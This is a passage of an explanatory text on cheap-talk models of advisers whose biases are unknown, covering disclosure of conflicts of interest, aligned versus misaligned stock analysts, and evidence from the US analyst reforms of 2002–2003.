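Real commissions can take many values. In a 2005 working paper, *Advice from an expert with unknown motives*, Dimitrakas and Sarafidis studied an adviser whose bias may lie anywhere in a continuous range. In their main example, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Calderón Sánchez (2009), in *Cheap talk con incertidumbre en las preferencias del experto*, reports their result that equilibria exist with any number of messages, however large.

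An adviser who wants a very low action can't have a large bias. If the adviser wants action x, for any x up to 1, the state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and x, so the expected bias is x/2. As x falls toward 0, the conflict of interest disappears and the adviser can make finer and finer distinctions. In the equilibrium with no limit on the number of messages, the highest cut is at about x = 0.31, and each cut below it is about a fifth of the one above. An adviser with a bias above 0.31 sends the top message whatever the state.

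These messages carry little information. The adviser sends the top one 95% of the time, and the decision maker's expected loss is 0.0752, not far below the 0.0833 from babbling. Disclosing the bias lowers the loss to 0.0721. Three quarters of the possible biases are above 1/4, so most advisers can't convey anything once their bias is disclosed, but the decision maker learns a good deal from the rest. If the biases are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, hiding them is slightly better, with a loss of 0.0372 compared with 0.0384 under disclosure. Chakraborty and Harbaugh cite Dimitrakas and Sarafidis for the claim that revealing a bias of uncertain size can hurt communication, which is true in the second example but not the first.

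Calderón Sánchez changed the example so that the bias may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The average bias is then zero, and opposite biases cancel as they did for the doctors, but this doesn't help the decision maker. When x is between 0 and 1, every state is equally likely, so the adviser's ideal action gives no information about the state, and the decision maker's best response to any message from the middle of the range is 1/2. Calderón Sánchez proves that no equilibrium has more than three different responses. The best equilibrium has responses of about 0.413, 0.5 and 0.587 and a loss of 0.0761, while disclosure again gives a loss of 0.0721. When the direction of a bias is uncertain, hiding it is therefore better than disclosing it only if the bias is unlikely to be very large.

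### Publishing part of the information

A policy can also disclose the bias partly, for example by publishing a broad category. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, ask how much a public study should reveal about the size of a conflict of interest when the adviser has no private knowledge of it. For example, a regional manager who knows local conditions advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. The manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially if future demand is strong, but neither knows what demand will be. Headquarters can commission a demand study, and both see its report before the manager gives advice.

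After any report, both parties know the expected conflict, and the manager's advice is exactly as informative as that of an adviser with a known bias of that size. The study can determine how the expected conflict varies between reports, but it can't lower the average.

Suppose the conflict is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2. If nobody knows which, the manager advises as if it were 0.15, and the loss is 0.0433. The loss is 0.0439 if only the manager knows, and 0.0458 if both know. Hiding the bias helps mostly because it replaces two different conflicts with their average, though the manager's private knowledge cancels a small part of that benefit.

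Averaging helps as long as the number of messages stays the same, because the loss then rises with the square of the conflict. But at the point where the adviser loses a message, the loss starts to rise more slowly, so an average close to that point is worse than a mixture of conflicts on either side of it. Jain and Roy prove that the best study never leaves the expected conflict exactly at such a point.

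In their main example, the conflict is 0.0249 if demand is weak and 0.26 if it is strong, with an average of 0.08. The losses from imperfect advice are:

| What the study reveals | Messages the manager can use | Loss from imperfect advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.0263 |
| Demand exactly | 5 if demand is weak, none if it is strong | 0.0259 |
| The best partial report | 4 after one report, 2 after the other | 0.0237 |

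The best study issues one of two reports, which leave expected conflicts of 0.027 and 0.146. Its vagueness also makes headquarters' forecast of demand less accurate, a loss of about 0.0006 compared with the exact study. Headquarters can avoid this loss by keeping the raw data to itself and publishing only the broad category, since the manager's incentives depend only on what is public.

Jain and Roy calculated the best study for a wide grid of possible conflicts. In about 38% of cases, the best study revealed the conflict only partly. When a study left some doubt after both reports, it reduced headquarters' loss by at most about 10%. These results assume that the manager speaks to headquarters directly. If a neutral mediator instead heard the manager and recommended an action, using a rule designed to serve headquarters as well as possible, the best policy would be to reveal the conflict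 fully.

### Would the adviser admit to the larger bias?

A law is unnecessary if advisers voluntarily declare their biases truthfully. But the first section showed that at least one kind of salesperson in the shop prefers to lie, whatever the customer offers in return for honesty.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this by adding up the two salespeople's incentives. The more biased salesperson gains 0.035 from being taken for the milder kind (0.1008 − 0.0658), while the milder one gains only 0.025 (0.0658 − 0.0408). For an honest declaration, the milder salesperson would have to gain at least as much as the more biased one. The customer can change both gains by changing how many messages follow each claim, but the difference between them never reaches zero.

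In general, let the two biases be b₁ and b₂, with b₂ the larger, and suppose that n messages follow a claim of b₁ and k messages follow a claim of b₂. The more biased adviser gains more from the milder label than the milder adviser does, by

(b₂ − b₁)²(2 − 1/n − 1/k).

This difference is positive unless n and k are both 1, in which case the decision maker ignores the advice after either claim. In the shop, n and k are both 2, and the difference is 0.01. The more biased adviser dislikes low responses more, and responses are lower after an adviser admits a large bias, so claiming a small bias matters more to the more biased adviser than to the less biased one.

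Bhattacharjee and colleagues also let the decision maker commit to a lottery over the equilibria that follow each claim, but that doesn't help either. The proofs rule out only declarations that reveal the bias completely.

### Two advisers competing for one job

Competition can make honest declarations possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider two advisers who each declare a bias before either knows the state. The decision maker hires one, and only that one learns the state and gives advice.

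In their example, the possible biases are 1/6 and 1/5. If both advisers claim the same bias, the decision maker hires one by coin toss and listens to the advice. If the claims differ, the decision maker hires the adviser who claimed the smaller bias but ignores the advice. An adviser who isn't hired has a loss of 0.1233, the same as a more biased adviser who is hired and ignored.

A more biased adviser therefore gains something only if the rival makes the same claim. If both admit to the larger bias, the winner's loss is 0.1008. If both claim the smaller one, a more biased winner's loss is only 0.0881. Lying can therefore bring the larger gain, but if the rival is honest, it helps only when the rival is milder, while admitting the larger bias helps only when the rival is also more biased. The more biased adviser is honest if the probability of a more biased rival is above 0.61. Above 0.81,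 however, a milder adviser prefers to claim the larger bias, because that claim is then more likely to get a hearing. Both kinds are honest only when the probability is between 0.61 and 0.81.

The decision maker gives up a lot of information to get this honesty. If the probability of the larger bias is 0.7, the two claims differ 42% of the time, and the decision maker then learns nothing. The expected loss is 0.0692, higher than the 0.0569 from consulting a single adviser whose bias stays hidden. The threat to ignore the advice is also hard to believe, because when the claims differ, the decision maker has just hired an adviser of known bias, and both would do better if they started communicating.

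Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise that this equilibrium is bad for the decision maker, and they propose another in which the decision maker always listens. When the advisers claim different biases, a public lottery gives the one who admitted the larger bias a 0.65 probability of being hired. The more biased adviser must also lose an extra 0.17 if not hired. With biases of 0.072 and 0.2, both kinds of adviser are honest if the probability of the larger bias is between 0.068 and 0.092.

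They conclude that the decision maker is then better off than in any equilibrium without declarations, but their example doesn't support this. The comparison assumes that an adviser with a hidden bias can use at most two messages, which by their formula is true only when the probability is above 0.118. At a probability of 0.08, there is a three-message equilibrium with a hidden bias, and its expected loss is 0.0261, slightly lower than the 0.0269 from honest declarations. Competition can make advisers honest about their biases, but whether the decision maker gains from it remains open.

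### Asking for a second opinion

The decision maker could also listen to both advisers. Valsecchi (2008), in *Learning from Experts*, reports Krishna and Morgan's result that, when biases are known, a decision maker who hears two fully informed advisers in turn always gains from consulting both if they lean in opposite directions. That guarantee doesn't cover two salespeople on commission, since both lean the same way.

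If the biases are unknown, a second adviser may be more candid than the first. Thordal-Le Quement, in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, summarizes a 2010 model by Li in which each of two advisers may be biased upward, downward or not at all. In that model, every way of consulting two advisers is better than consulting one. When both speak at the same time, each says what he would have said alone, so the decision maker gains a second opinion without losing any information from the first.

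That can change if the decision maker hears one adviser and then decides whether to ask another. In Thordal-Le Quement's simplest example, the state is −1, 0 or 1, with equal probability. Some advisers are honest, and the others want the highest action possible. If the decision maker can commit to consulting only one adviser, the honest advisers report the exact state and the biased ones always say "high". If a second consultation is free, the decision maker will ask again after hearing "high". When the true state is −1, a biased adviser then risks being exposed by an honest one and may prefer to say "medium", after which the decision maker would stop asking. Honest advisers can still report the exact state only if they make up fewer than half of all advisers. Otherwise, in the equilibrium Thordal-Le Quement considers, they report only whether the state is −1.

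If 95% of advisers are honest, the expected loss is 0.077 when the decision maker commits to one consultation and 0.169 when they are free to ask again. A larger share of honest advisers can also increase the loss. With two consultations, it jumps from 0.292 to 0.333 as the honest share passes one half. Without advice, it would be 0.667. Thordal-Le Quement finds in a more general model that the decision maker may also lose when more advisers are available or when consulting them becomes cheaper.

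Two advisers may also have the same source. Battaggion and Karakoç study this problem in *On the bright side of correlation information transmission* (2022), which followed Karakoç's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (2022). They point out that most models of advisers with unknown biases assume independent sources. In their model, each adviser sees only a signal, "high" or "low", which is more likely to be "high" when the state is higher. With probability k, both signals come from the same source. Each adviser is either moderate or radical, and the two report at the same time.

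Honesty is harder to sustain when advisers share a source. If the decision maker believes both reports, a false "high" raises the action by 1/(2(2 + k)), and an adviser lies only if the bias is more than half that amount. With independent sources, advisers with biases up to 1/8 are honest because a lie would push the action further than they want. With a shared source, the limit falls to 1/12 because each report has less influence, so a lie overshoots by less.

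When the radical advisers are too biased for this, they say "high" whatever they have seen, and only the moderate ones report truthfully. Battaggion and Karakoç show that a shared source can then be better for the decision maker than independent ones, if radicals are common and the signals are strongly correlated. If one adviser says "low" and the other says "high", and their sources are independent, the "high" might be a genuine signal, so the decision maker has to give it some weight. If both advisers saw the same signal, the "high" must come from a radical, and the decision maker can disregard it.

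However, the advantage is tiny. If four in five advisers are radical, the expected loss is 0.07724 when both see the same signal and 0.07729 when their signals are independent. If four in five are moderate, independent signals are clearly better, with an expected loss of 0.0526 rather than 0.0577.

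## A stock analyst who may be honest or may inflate

Unlike the customer in the shop, who knew which way the salespeople were biased, an investor who reads a stock report may not know whether the analyst is biased at all. Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms, which publish their research for clients. Some analysts only want investors to value a company correctly, and others want a higher valuation than the facts support. *Analyst reputation, communication and information acquisition* (Meng, 2012) gives several reasons why an analyst might want a higher valuation. The brokerage may be underwriting the company's shares, it earns commissions when clients trade, and its clients or the company may press for a favourable report. Favourable reports also generate more trading than unfavourable ones, because selling shares one doesn't own is costly and many institutions face limits on it.

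Morgan and Stocken built their model around this doubt. They called the two types of analyst "unbiased" and "biased" in their 1998 working paper, and described the analysts' incentives as "aligned" or "misaligned" in the published article. An aligned analyst has a bias of zero, and a misaligned one has a positive bias b. The investor knows only p, the probability that the analyst is misaligned. Hiding the adviser's bias can lose more information here than it did in the shop, because an investor who could identify an aligned analyst would learn the whole truth.

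### The market and the two analysts

Let the state θ be the true value of a company, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the investor's action a be the value the investor puts on it. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, adopts Morgan and Stocken's formula for what a misaligned analyst wants:

2ba − (a − θ)².

The first term is the benefit of a higher valuation, and the second is what the analyst loses when the investor does badly on the advice. This expression differs from −(a − θ − b)² only by terms that the investor's action doesn't affect. A misaligned analyst therefore behaves exactly like a salesperson with a bias of b, and wants the valuation to be θ + b.

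The aligned analyst is also strategic. He need not report the truth, and he sends whichever message brings the investor's valuation closest to θ. In Blanes i Vidal's own model, by contrast, an honest analyst always reports what he believes, perhaps because of a code of ethics or the fear of a fine. The misaligned analyst in that model exaggerates more as the news gets better, so the investor gives less and less weight to higher forecasts and beyond some point stops responding to further increases. Very good news loses credibility under either assumption.

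### Bad news gets through, the best news doesn't

Full revelation is impossible if investors have any doubt about the analyst's incentives. If aligned analysts reported every value exactly and investors believed them, a misaligned analyst with a bias of 0.26 who saw a value of 0.30 would report 0.56. Investors who understood this would estimate a value below 0.56 when they saw that report, so an aligned analyst who saw 0.56 would have a reason to report a higher value. The argument holds for any positive p and any positive b.

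The investor can still learn some of the truth. Suppose the bias is so large that a misaligned analyst always wants the highest possible valuation, and so sends the most favourable message whatever the company is worth. Any less favourable message must then come from an aligned analyst, who has no reason to distort it, so the investor can believe it completely. Meng applies the same reasoning to an analyst's last report, where a low report proves that the analyst is aligned, but how much the investor believes a high report depends on the analyst's reputation.

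The top message is the only one that both types of analyst send. Let *a* now be the investor's response to it. An aligned analyst who sees a value below *a* reports it exactly. One who sees a value above *a* sends the top message, because *a* is the closest response available. An aligned analyst therefore cannot reveal exact values above *a*.

To find the ceiling, note that the response has to equal the average value of the companies that receive the top message. Aligned analysts send it with probability (1 − p)(1 − a), and their companies are worth (1 + a)/2 on average, which is (1 − a)/2 above the response. Misaligned analysts send it with probability p, and their companies are worth 1/2 on average, which is a − 1/2 below the response. The excess and the shortfall must balance:

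(1 − p)(1 − a) · (1 − a)/2 = p(a − 1/2), or (1 − p)(1 − a)² = p(2a − 1).

The solution is a = 1/(1 + √p). The ceiling is 0.586 if half of all analysts are misaligned and 0.760 if one in ten is. Because of the square root, even a small share of misaligned analysts lowers the ceiling considerably. If one in a hundred is misaligned, the ceiling falls to 0.909, and investors can no longer tell the best 9% of companies apart.

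This equilibrium requires the misaligned analyst's bias to be at least a. An analyst with a smaller bias who saw a worthless company would want a valuation of b, and could get it by reporting b. A report of b would then no longer prove that the analyst was aligned.

Morgan and Stocken state that, under certain conditions, an aligned analyst can credibly convey unfavourable information but never favourable information. In this example, "favourable" has to mean close to the top of the range. The ceiling is always above 1/2, so an aligned analyst can establish that a company is a little better than average, or considerably better when p = 0.1.

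Wang (2009), in *Reputation acquisition of underwriter analysts*, finds a similar equilibrium when the value of a company has no upper or lower limit, and compares it to one that Morgan and Stocken call "semi-responsive". Wang's ceiling rises with the share of aligned analysts and in proportion to the standard deviation of company values. If values are normally distributed and half of analysts are aligned, the ceiling under Wang's formula is 0.28 standard deviations above the mean. For a uniform distribution it is 0.30, so the shape of the distribution makes little difference in this case.

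Wang also proved that no equilibrium can raise the investor's belief above this ceiling. This makes choosing an equilibrium much easier, because the same one is best for the investor and both types of analyst, even though the misaligned analyst wants the investor's belief to be as high as possible and the other two want it to be as accurate as possible.

Blanes i Vidal doubts that the result matters much in practice. An aligned analyst can convey exact information only through messages that a misaligned one would never use, and the range of these messages ends at the lowest possible value plus the misaligned analyst's bias. He considers this range very small in most real cases, and it disappears if values have no lower limit. Yet in Wang's model, values have no lower limit either, and the aligned analyst still reveals everything below the ceiling.

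The two models differ in how the misaligned analyst inflates. Wang's analyst wants investors to think as highly as possible of the company, however bad it is, as if the bias were infinite, and so never sends a low report. An analyst with a moderate bias reports a terrible company as merely bad, which makes bad reports ambiguous too. A warning is therefore reliable if misaligned analysts recommend even their worst companies, but hardly any report is reliable if they add a little to every valuation.

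### Why ratings come in a few categories

Brokers usually give a share one of a few labels. *Rating on a Curve* quotes a scale on which "buy" means an expected return above 15% over the next year for a small company, "hold" means between −10% and +15%, and "fully valued" and "sell" are for expected losses. JP Morgan's scale is relative, so an "overweight" share is one the analyst expects to do better than the average of the shares he or his team covers.

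Morgan and Stocken showed that categorical ratings like these can arise as equilibria, without any rule that imposes them. The reason is the analyst's expected bias at each ideal valuation x. Suppose the misaligned analyst's bias is 0.1 and p = 1/2. Only aligned analysts have ideals below 0.1, so the expected bias there is zero. From 0.1 to 1 both types are equally common, so the expected bias is 0.05. Each category in that range must be 0.2 wider than the one below it, by the same rule that gave 4b for a known bias.

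In the most informative equilibrium, aligned analysts report values up to 0.093 exactly. Above that, only four responses are possible: 0.093, 0.108, 0.323 and 0.738. The top category covers every ideal valuation above 0.530. The investor gets precise information about the worst companies and only a rough grade for the rest.

When exact reports would be credible, a few ratings do nearly as well. If the bias is large and p is 1/2, the investor's expected loss is 0.0572 with unlimited messages, 0.0585 with three ratings and 0.0608 with two, compared with 0.0833 from babbling.

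With three ratings, aligned analysts say "sell" for values below 0.232, "hold" up to 0.465 and "buy" above that, while misaligned analysts always say "buy". About 77% of all reports are then "buy", and the rest are split equally between "hold" and "sell". Gick and Weissensteiner (2018), in *Analysts' Disagreement and Investor Decisions*, say that an excess of favourable reports is a general feature of Morgan and Stocken's rating equilibria. Aligned analysts contribute to this excess. Investors discount a "buy" and value the company at 0.581, but after a "hold" they value it at 0.349, so an aligned analyst whose company is worth exactly 0.5 prefers to say "buy".

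Real reports often contain a price target as well as a label. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies an analyst who bases the target on a private valuation model and incurs a penalty for departing from that model. If the penalty is zero, the target is cheap talk. With any positive penalty, however small, the investor learns almost everything in some equilibria, although the analyst has to inflate the numbers heavily. A label and a number together inform the investor better than either alone when the conflict of interest is moderate, but labels alone do better than the combination when it is small. The investor in this model knows the analyst's motives, so it remains open how far a price target would raise the limit on what an investor can learn when those motives are in doubt.

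### Disclosure when the bias is large

Now suppose a law makes each analyst's incentives public. An aligned analyst then reveals everything, and the investor's loss is zero. A misaligned analyst with a bias of 1/4 or more conveys nothing, and the loss is 1/12. The average loss under disclosure is therefore p/12.

Under nondisclosure, with a bias of at least a, the average loss is (1 − a)²/3. Substituting a = 1/(1 + √p) shows that this is 4a² times the loss under disclosure. Since a is always more than 1/2, disclosure is better for the investor whatever the share of misaligned analysts.

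| Chance of misalignment, p | Ceiling, a | Loss with an aligned analyst, hidden | Loss with a misaligned analyst, hidden | Average, hidden | Average, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.0003 | 0.2507 | 0.0028 | 0.0008 |
| 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.0046 | 0.1508 | 0.0192 | 0.0083 |
| 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.0123 | 0.1111 | 0.0370 | 0.0208 |
| 0.50 | 0.586 | 0.0237 | 0.0907 | 0.0572 | 0.0417 |
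| 0.90 | 0.513 | 0.0385 | 0.0835 | 0.0790 | 0.0750 |

Hiding the bias hurts the investor whether the analyst is aligned or misaligned. Aligned analysts can no longer convey the best news. Misaligned analysts convey nothing under either policy, but they also mislead the investor when their bias is hidden. An investor who knew the analyst was misaligned would ignore the report and choose 1/2, but one who doesn't know chooses *a* after a "buy" report, which is too high on average for a misaligned analyst's companies.

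That second harm is greatest when misaligned analysts are rare, because investors then trust the top message most. With p = 0.1, an investor who gets a misaligned analyst has an expected loss of 0.1508, nearly twice the loss from having no advice. As p approaches zero, the average losses with and without disclosure both become small, but the loss without disclosure approaches four times the loss with it.

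### A moderate bias can reverse the result

Chakraborty and Harbaugh credit Morgan and Stocken with showing that revealing a bias can hurt communication when its size is uncertain. This is true for some biases. If the analyst is equally likely to be honest or misaligned, and the misaligned analyst has a bias of 0.26, nondisclosure gives an average loss of 0.0381. Disclosure gives a higher average loss of 0.0417, because a bias of 0.26 is just past the point where communication with the misaligned analyst breaks down. The loss under disclosure is the same for any larger bias.

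In the hidden equilibrium, aligned analysts report values below 0.216 exactly. Otherwise, analysts say "medium" or "high", and the investor responds with valuations of 0.216 and 0.636 respectively. The halfway point between these is 0.426, so an analyst says "medium" if his ideal valuation is between 0.216 and 0.426, and "high" if it is above that. An aligned analyst therefore says "medium" when the true value is between 0.216 and 0.426. A misaligned analyst's ideal is 0.26 above the true value, so he says "medium" when the true value is between 0 and 0.166.

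Each response equals the average value of the companies given that rating. Companies that aligned analysts rate "medium" are worth 0.321 on average, and those that misaligned analysts rate "medium" are worth 0.083. Weighting these averages by the lengths of their ranges, 0.210 and 0.166, gives 0.216. For "high" companies, the averages are 0.713 for aligned analysts and 0.583 for misaligned analysts, and the lengths are 0.574 and 0.834, which gives 0.636.

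A misaligned analyst with a very bad company now says "medium", which he would never do with a larger bias. If the company is worth 0.10, for example, he would like a valuation of 0.36, and the 0.216 that follows "medium" is closer to that than 0.636. The investor's loss with this analyst falls from 0.0833 under disclosure to 0.0540. With an aligned analyst, the loss rises from zero to 0.0223, which is less than the 0.0293 reduction with the misaligned one.

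The next table gives the investor's losses for other biases when p is 1/2. The loss with an aligned analyst under disclosure is always zero.

| Misaligned analyst's bias | Aligned, hidden | Misaligned, disclosed | Misaligned, hidden | Average, disclosed | Average, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0128 | 0.0308 | 0.0195 | 0.0154 | 0.0162 |
| 0.20 | 0.0198 | 0.0608 | 0.0411 | 0.0304 | 0.0305 |
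| 0.26 | 0.0223 | 0.0833 | 0.0540 | 0.0417 | 0.0381 |
| 0.30 | 0.0235 | 0.0833 | 0.0629 | 0.0417 | 0.0432 |
| 0.40 | 0.0245 | 0.0833 | 0.0814 | 0.0417 | 0.0529 |
| 0.586 or more | 0.0237 | 0.0833 | 0.0907 | 0.0417 | 0.0572 |

Hiding the bias is better for biases between about 0.20 and 0.29. At 0.20, as in the shop where half the salespeople earn no commission, the two policies do almost equally well. For smaller biases, disclosure is usually better, but hiding is slightly better in some narrow ranges. At a bias of 1/12, for example, a misaligned analyst whose bias is disclosed can no longer use a third interval, and hiding the bias lowers the average loss by just under 2%.

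The expected bias at x explains the reversal. If the misaligned analyst's bias is 0.26, the expected bias is zero for ideals below 0.26, where every analyst is aligned, 0.13 for ideals between 0.26 and 1, where both types are equally common, and 0.26 for ideals above 1. Communication is impossible with a known bias of 0.26 but possible with an expected bias of 0.13, and the misaligned analyst benefits because aligned analysts can have most of the same ideals as he does.

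With a bias of 0.8, the two types share ideals only between 0.8 and 1. Four out of five misaligned analysts have ideals above 1, where the conflict is the full 0.8, and even the misaligned analyst covering the worst company wants more than the investor will ever give. Averaging therefore barely moderates the misaligned analyst, while the aligned one still loses credibility at the top. The gain in precision that Li and Madarász found for the more biased adviser shrinks here as the bias grows and disappears at 0.586.

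Whether disclosure helps also depends on how likely the analyst is to be misaligned. If only one analyst in ten is misaligned, disclosure is slightly better even at a bias of 0.26, with a loss of 0.0083 against 0.0092 without it. Nondisclosure then improves only one report in ten and makes the other nine less precise.

### Who pays for the suspicion

When misaligned analysts always recommend buying, investors still believe an aligned analyst's warning, but they discount excellent news. Suppose the company is worth 1, the highest possible value. If the probability p that the analyst is misaligned is 1/2, the investor values the company at 0.586, and nothing an aligned analyst says can raise that figure. Even with p = 0.1, the investor undervalues it by 0.24.

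Uncertainty about the analyst's bias also affects the companies. Companies are worth 1/2 on average whether their analyst is aligned or misaligned. But with p = 1/2 and a large bias, investors value the aligned analyst's companies at 0.414 on average and the misaligned analyst's at 0.586. Investors value companies correctly on average overall, so the inflated companies gain at the expense of the others. When only one analyst in ten is misaligned, the average valuations are 0.471 and 0.760, so companies with an aligned analyst lose 0.029 on average, while those with a misaligned analyst gain 0.260.

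The investor loses by undervaluing some companies and overvaluing others, despite being fully rational and correct on average. Blanes i Vidal found that share prices react more strongly to bad forecasts than to good ones, as they should if investors discount good news. But investors who discount good news still cannot tell which favourable reports are true.

Aligned analysts would therefore welcome a law requiring all analysts to disclose their incentives, even at a bias of 0.26, where the investor on average prefers secrecy. Misaligned analysts would oppose it, and at that bias it would raise their expected loss from 0.087 to 0.151. Without such a law, an aligned analyst gains nothing by announcing that he has no conflict of interest, because a misaligned one would announce the same. He can try to build a reputation if investors will consult him again, but in a single report his best evidence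 of honesty is a low rating, which doesn't help him when the company is good.

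## How investors and regulators dealt with real analysts

In the late 1990s, many American stock analysts worked for investment banks that earned fees from the companies the analysts rated. A favourable rating could help the bank win a company's next share issue, and analysts' pay often depended on the business they helped bring in. On the day Merrill Lynch began covering the internet company GoTo.com, an institutional client emailed its star analyst, Henry Blodget, to ask what was so interesting about the company "except banking fees". Blodget replied "nothin". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, quoted the emails when it announced charges against the bank and Blodget in *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003).

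That client suspected a conflict and could ask about it privately. Investors who had only the published report had to decide how far to trust it, as in Morgan and Stocken's model.

### What share prices show

If investors suspect that some analysts inflate their reports, they should react less to good news than to bad. Blanes i Vidal tested this with a large database of earnings forecasts, which are easier to check than ratings because the company later announces what it earned. He measured how far each forecast was from the consensus (what the market already expected) and how the share price moved on the day the forecast came out.

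| Forecast | Actual earnings, on average | Share price that day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents above consensus | 2 cents above | +0.15% |
| 10 cents below consensus | 13 cents below | −0.7% |

Investors were right to treat good and bad news differently. The price fell by about 0.05% for each cent of bad news that turned out to be true, and rose by about 0.08% for each cent of good news that did. So investors didn't discount good news too heavily relative to what the forecasts were worth, and may have discounted it slightly too little.

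Blanes i Vidal also looked at analysts whose past forecasts had mostly been too high. When one of them forecast earnings 10 cents above consensus, the share price did not rise, whereas it rose by 0.27% after such a forecast from an analyst without that record. This fits the prediction that suspicion weakens the response to good news. But an analyst whose forecasts have mostly been too high may be incompetent or unlucky rather than biased, and investors would have reason to discount the forecasts in that case too.

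Share prices mostly reflect the behaviour of large investors. Blanes i Vidal cites a New York Stock Exchange count from May 2000 in which institutions accounted for 64% of orders and individuals for 4%. Individuals could therefore misread every analyst's report without much effect on share prices.

### Large and small traders

*Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) separated investors into two groups by the size of their trades. It used NYSE trading records from 1993 to 2002 to look for unusual buying or selling after analysts issued recommendations. Only 4.5% of the recommendations were negative. Ratings were even more favourable when the analyst was "affiliated", meaning that the analyst's firm belonged to a bank that underwrote the rated company's securities.

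| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy, if the analyst is unaffiliated | Buy, whether or not the analyst is affiliated |
| Buy | No unusual trading | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No unusual trading |

Large traders read each rating as roughly one step worse than its label, while small traders took the labels literally. The model predicts that investors will sell on a "hold". In the earlier example with three ratings and half of analysts misaligned, a "hold" lowers the investor's valuation from 0.5 to 0.349.

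In the same example, suppose one credulous investor, among many rational ones, takes every "buy" literally, as if it came from an aligned analyst. This investor values the company at 0.732 after a "buy", when the right figure is 0.581. The credulous investor's expected loss is 0.0761, compared with 0.0585 for a rational investor and 0.0833 for one who ignores all advice. If three analysts in four are misaligned, the credulous investor's loss rises to 0.1011, so ignoring the advice would be better. A rational investor still does better by listening, with a loss of 0.0723.

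Small traders may not know which analysts are affiliated, since finding out takes effort. Malmendier and Shanthikumar give two reasons why this can't be the whole explanation. An investor who knew only that analysts are too favourable would still sell on a "hold", but small traders didn't. They also didn't react differently to recommendations from firms that never underwrite, although these firms are easy to identify and their ratings had the least upward bias.

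Besides being more sceptical, large traders may have had better information. In Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, the finance researcher Sinan Gokkaya points out that institutions pay for research and can talk to the analysts directly, as Blodget's client did. Some of their apparent skill at interpreting public ratings may come from these conversations. That would help explain how they avoid bad recommendations, but not why small traders take a "hold" literally when so few ratings are negative.

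It is less clear how much money small investors lost. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that a portfolio that took ratings at face value lost money, and that following affiliated analysts' ratings produced worse returns than following unaffiliated analysts' ratings over every period from three months to five years. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They measured conflicts by how much of the employer's revenue came from investment banking and brokerage. Banking conflicts made recommendations more optimistic, especially during the boom of the late 1990s, but prices and trading volumes responded as if the market understood this. The stock's performance in the year after an analyst changed a recommendation was unrelated to the size of the conflict.

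One study uses affiliation, a tie to a particular company, while Agrawal and Chen use a revenue share, which describes the whole firm. Their measure could therefore miss a conflict over one important client. They also examined changes in recommendations, whereas the literal strategy depends on the level of the rating. The difference matters for small investors. If the price already allows for the analyst's bias, someone who believes an inflated "buy" still pays a fair price and loses little on average, but otherwise that person overpays.

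Competition did not solve the problem. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts inflated their ratings more when more analysts covered the same share.

### The reforms of 2002 and 2003

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating Merrill Lynch in 2001. In May 2002 the bank agreed to pay $48 million to New York and $52 million to other states. None of the money went to individual investors, and Merrill admitted no wrongdoing (*No Money From Deal for Investors*, Los Angeles Times).

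That same month, the SEC approved Rule 2711 of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Among other things, the rule required every research report to state what percentage of the firm's ratings were "buy", "hold" and "sell", and what percentage of the companies in each category were banking clients.

Ten large firms then settled with federal and state regulators for about $1.4 billion, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) lists $875 million in penalties and repaid profits, $432.5 million for independent research, and $80 million for investor education. Two more banks joined the settlement in 2004. Blodget paid $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the industry.

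The settlement, usually called the Global Settlement, changed several parts of the advice game at once:

- Banks could no longer base analysts' pay on banking revenue, let bankers evaluate analysts, or send analysts to help win banking business. These terms were meant to reduce the bias itself.
- Merrill Lynch had to state on the first page of each report whether it did or sought banking business with the company. This told investors that a conflict might exist, but not how strongly it affected the analyst.
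- For five years, each firm had to give its customers research from at least three independent providers, and so a second opinion.
- Firms had to publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets, which let investors check an analyst's record.

The theoretical comparison of disclosure with nondisclosure holds the adviser's bias fixed and changes only what the decision maker knows about it. The American reforms, however, changed the bias, the information about it and the number of advisers within about a year, while share prices were falling.

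### Ratings before and after

Brokers' ratings became less favourable after the peak of the boom. Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006) studied the distribution of ratings in *Buys, holds, and sells*. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004) summarizes the research, which covered 438,000 recommendations from 463 firms. At the peak, 74% of ratings were "buy" and 2% were "sell". By the end of June 2003, 42% were "buy" and 17% were "sell".

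The decline in "buy" ratings began in mid-2000, before the new rules, and the researchers attribute part of it to the weakening economy and falling share prices. But it was steepest in the second half of 2002, when firms first had to publish their percentages. "Buy" ratings fell from 60% to 45% in those six months, and "sell" ratings rose from 5% to 14%. This is the best evidence that disclosure itself changed what analysts said. However, the firms were disclosing how often they recommended buying, which is easier to change than an analyst's motives because firms can quickly relabel shares.

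A rating is more informative when a firm gives it less freely. Barber and colleagues found that "buy" recommendations from the firms that issued them least often outperformed those from the firms that issued them most often by 0.5 percentage points a month. Downgrades to "hold" or "sell" were a better guide when they came from the most optimistic firms rather than the least optimistic, by 0.46 points a month. Both results fit the model, in which a message is more informative when it goes against what a biased analyst would want to say.

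Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found the same pattern over time. After the reforms, favourable ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and unfavourable ones became more common and less informative. Overall, recommendations became less informative. Many firms had also replaced their five rating categories with three, although in the model three ratings inform investors almost as well as unlimited messages.

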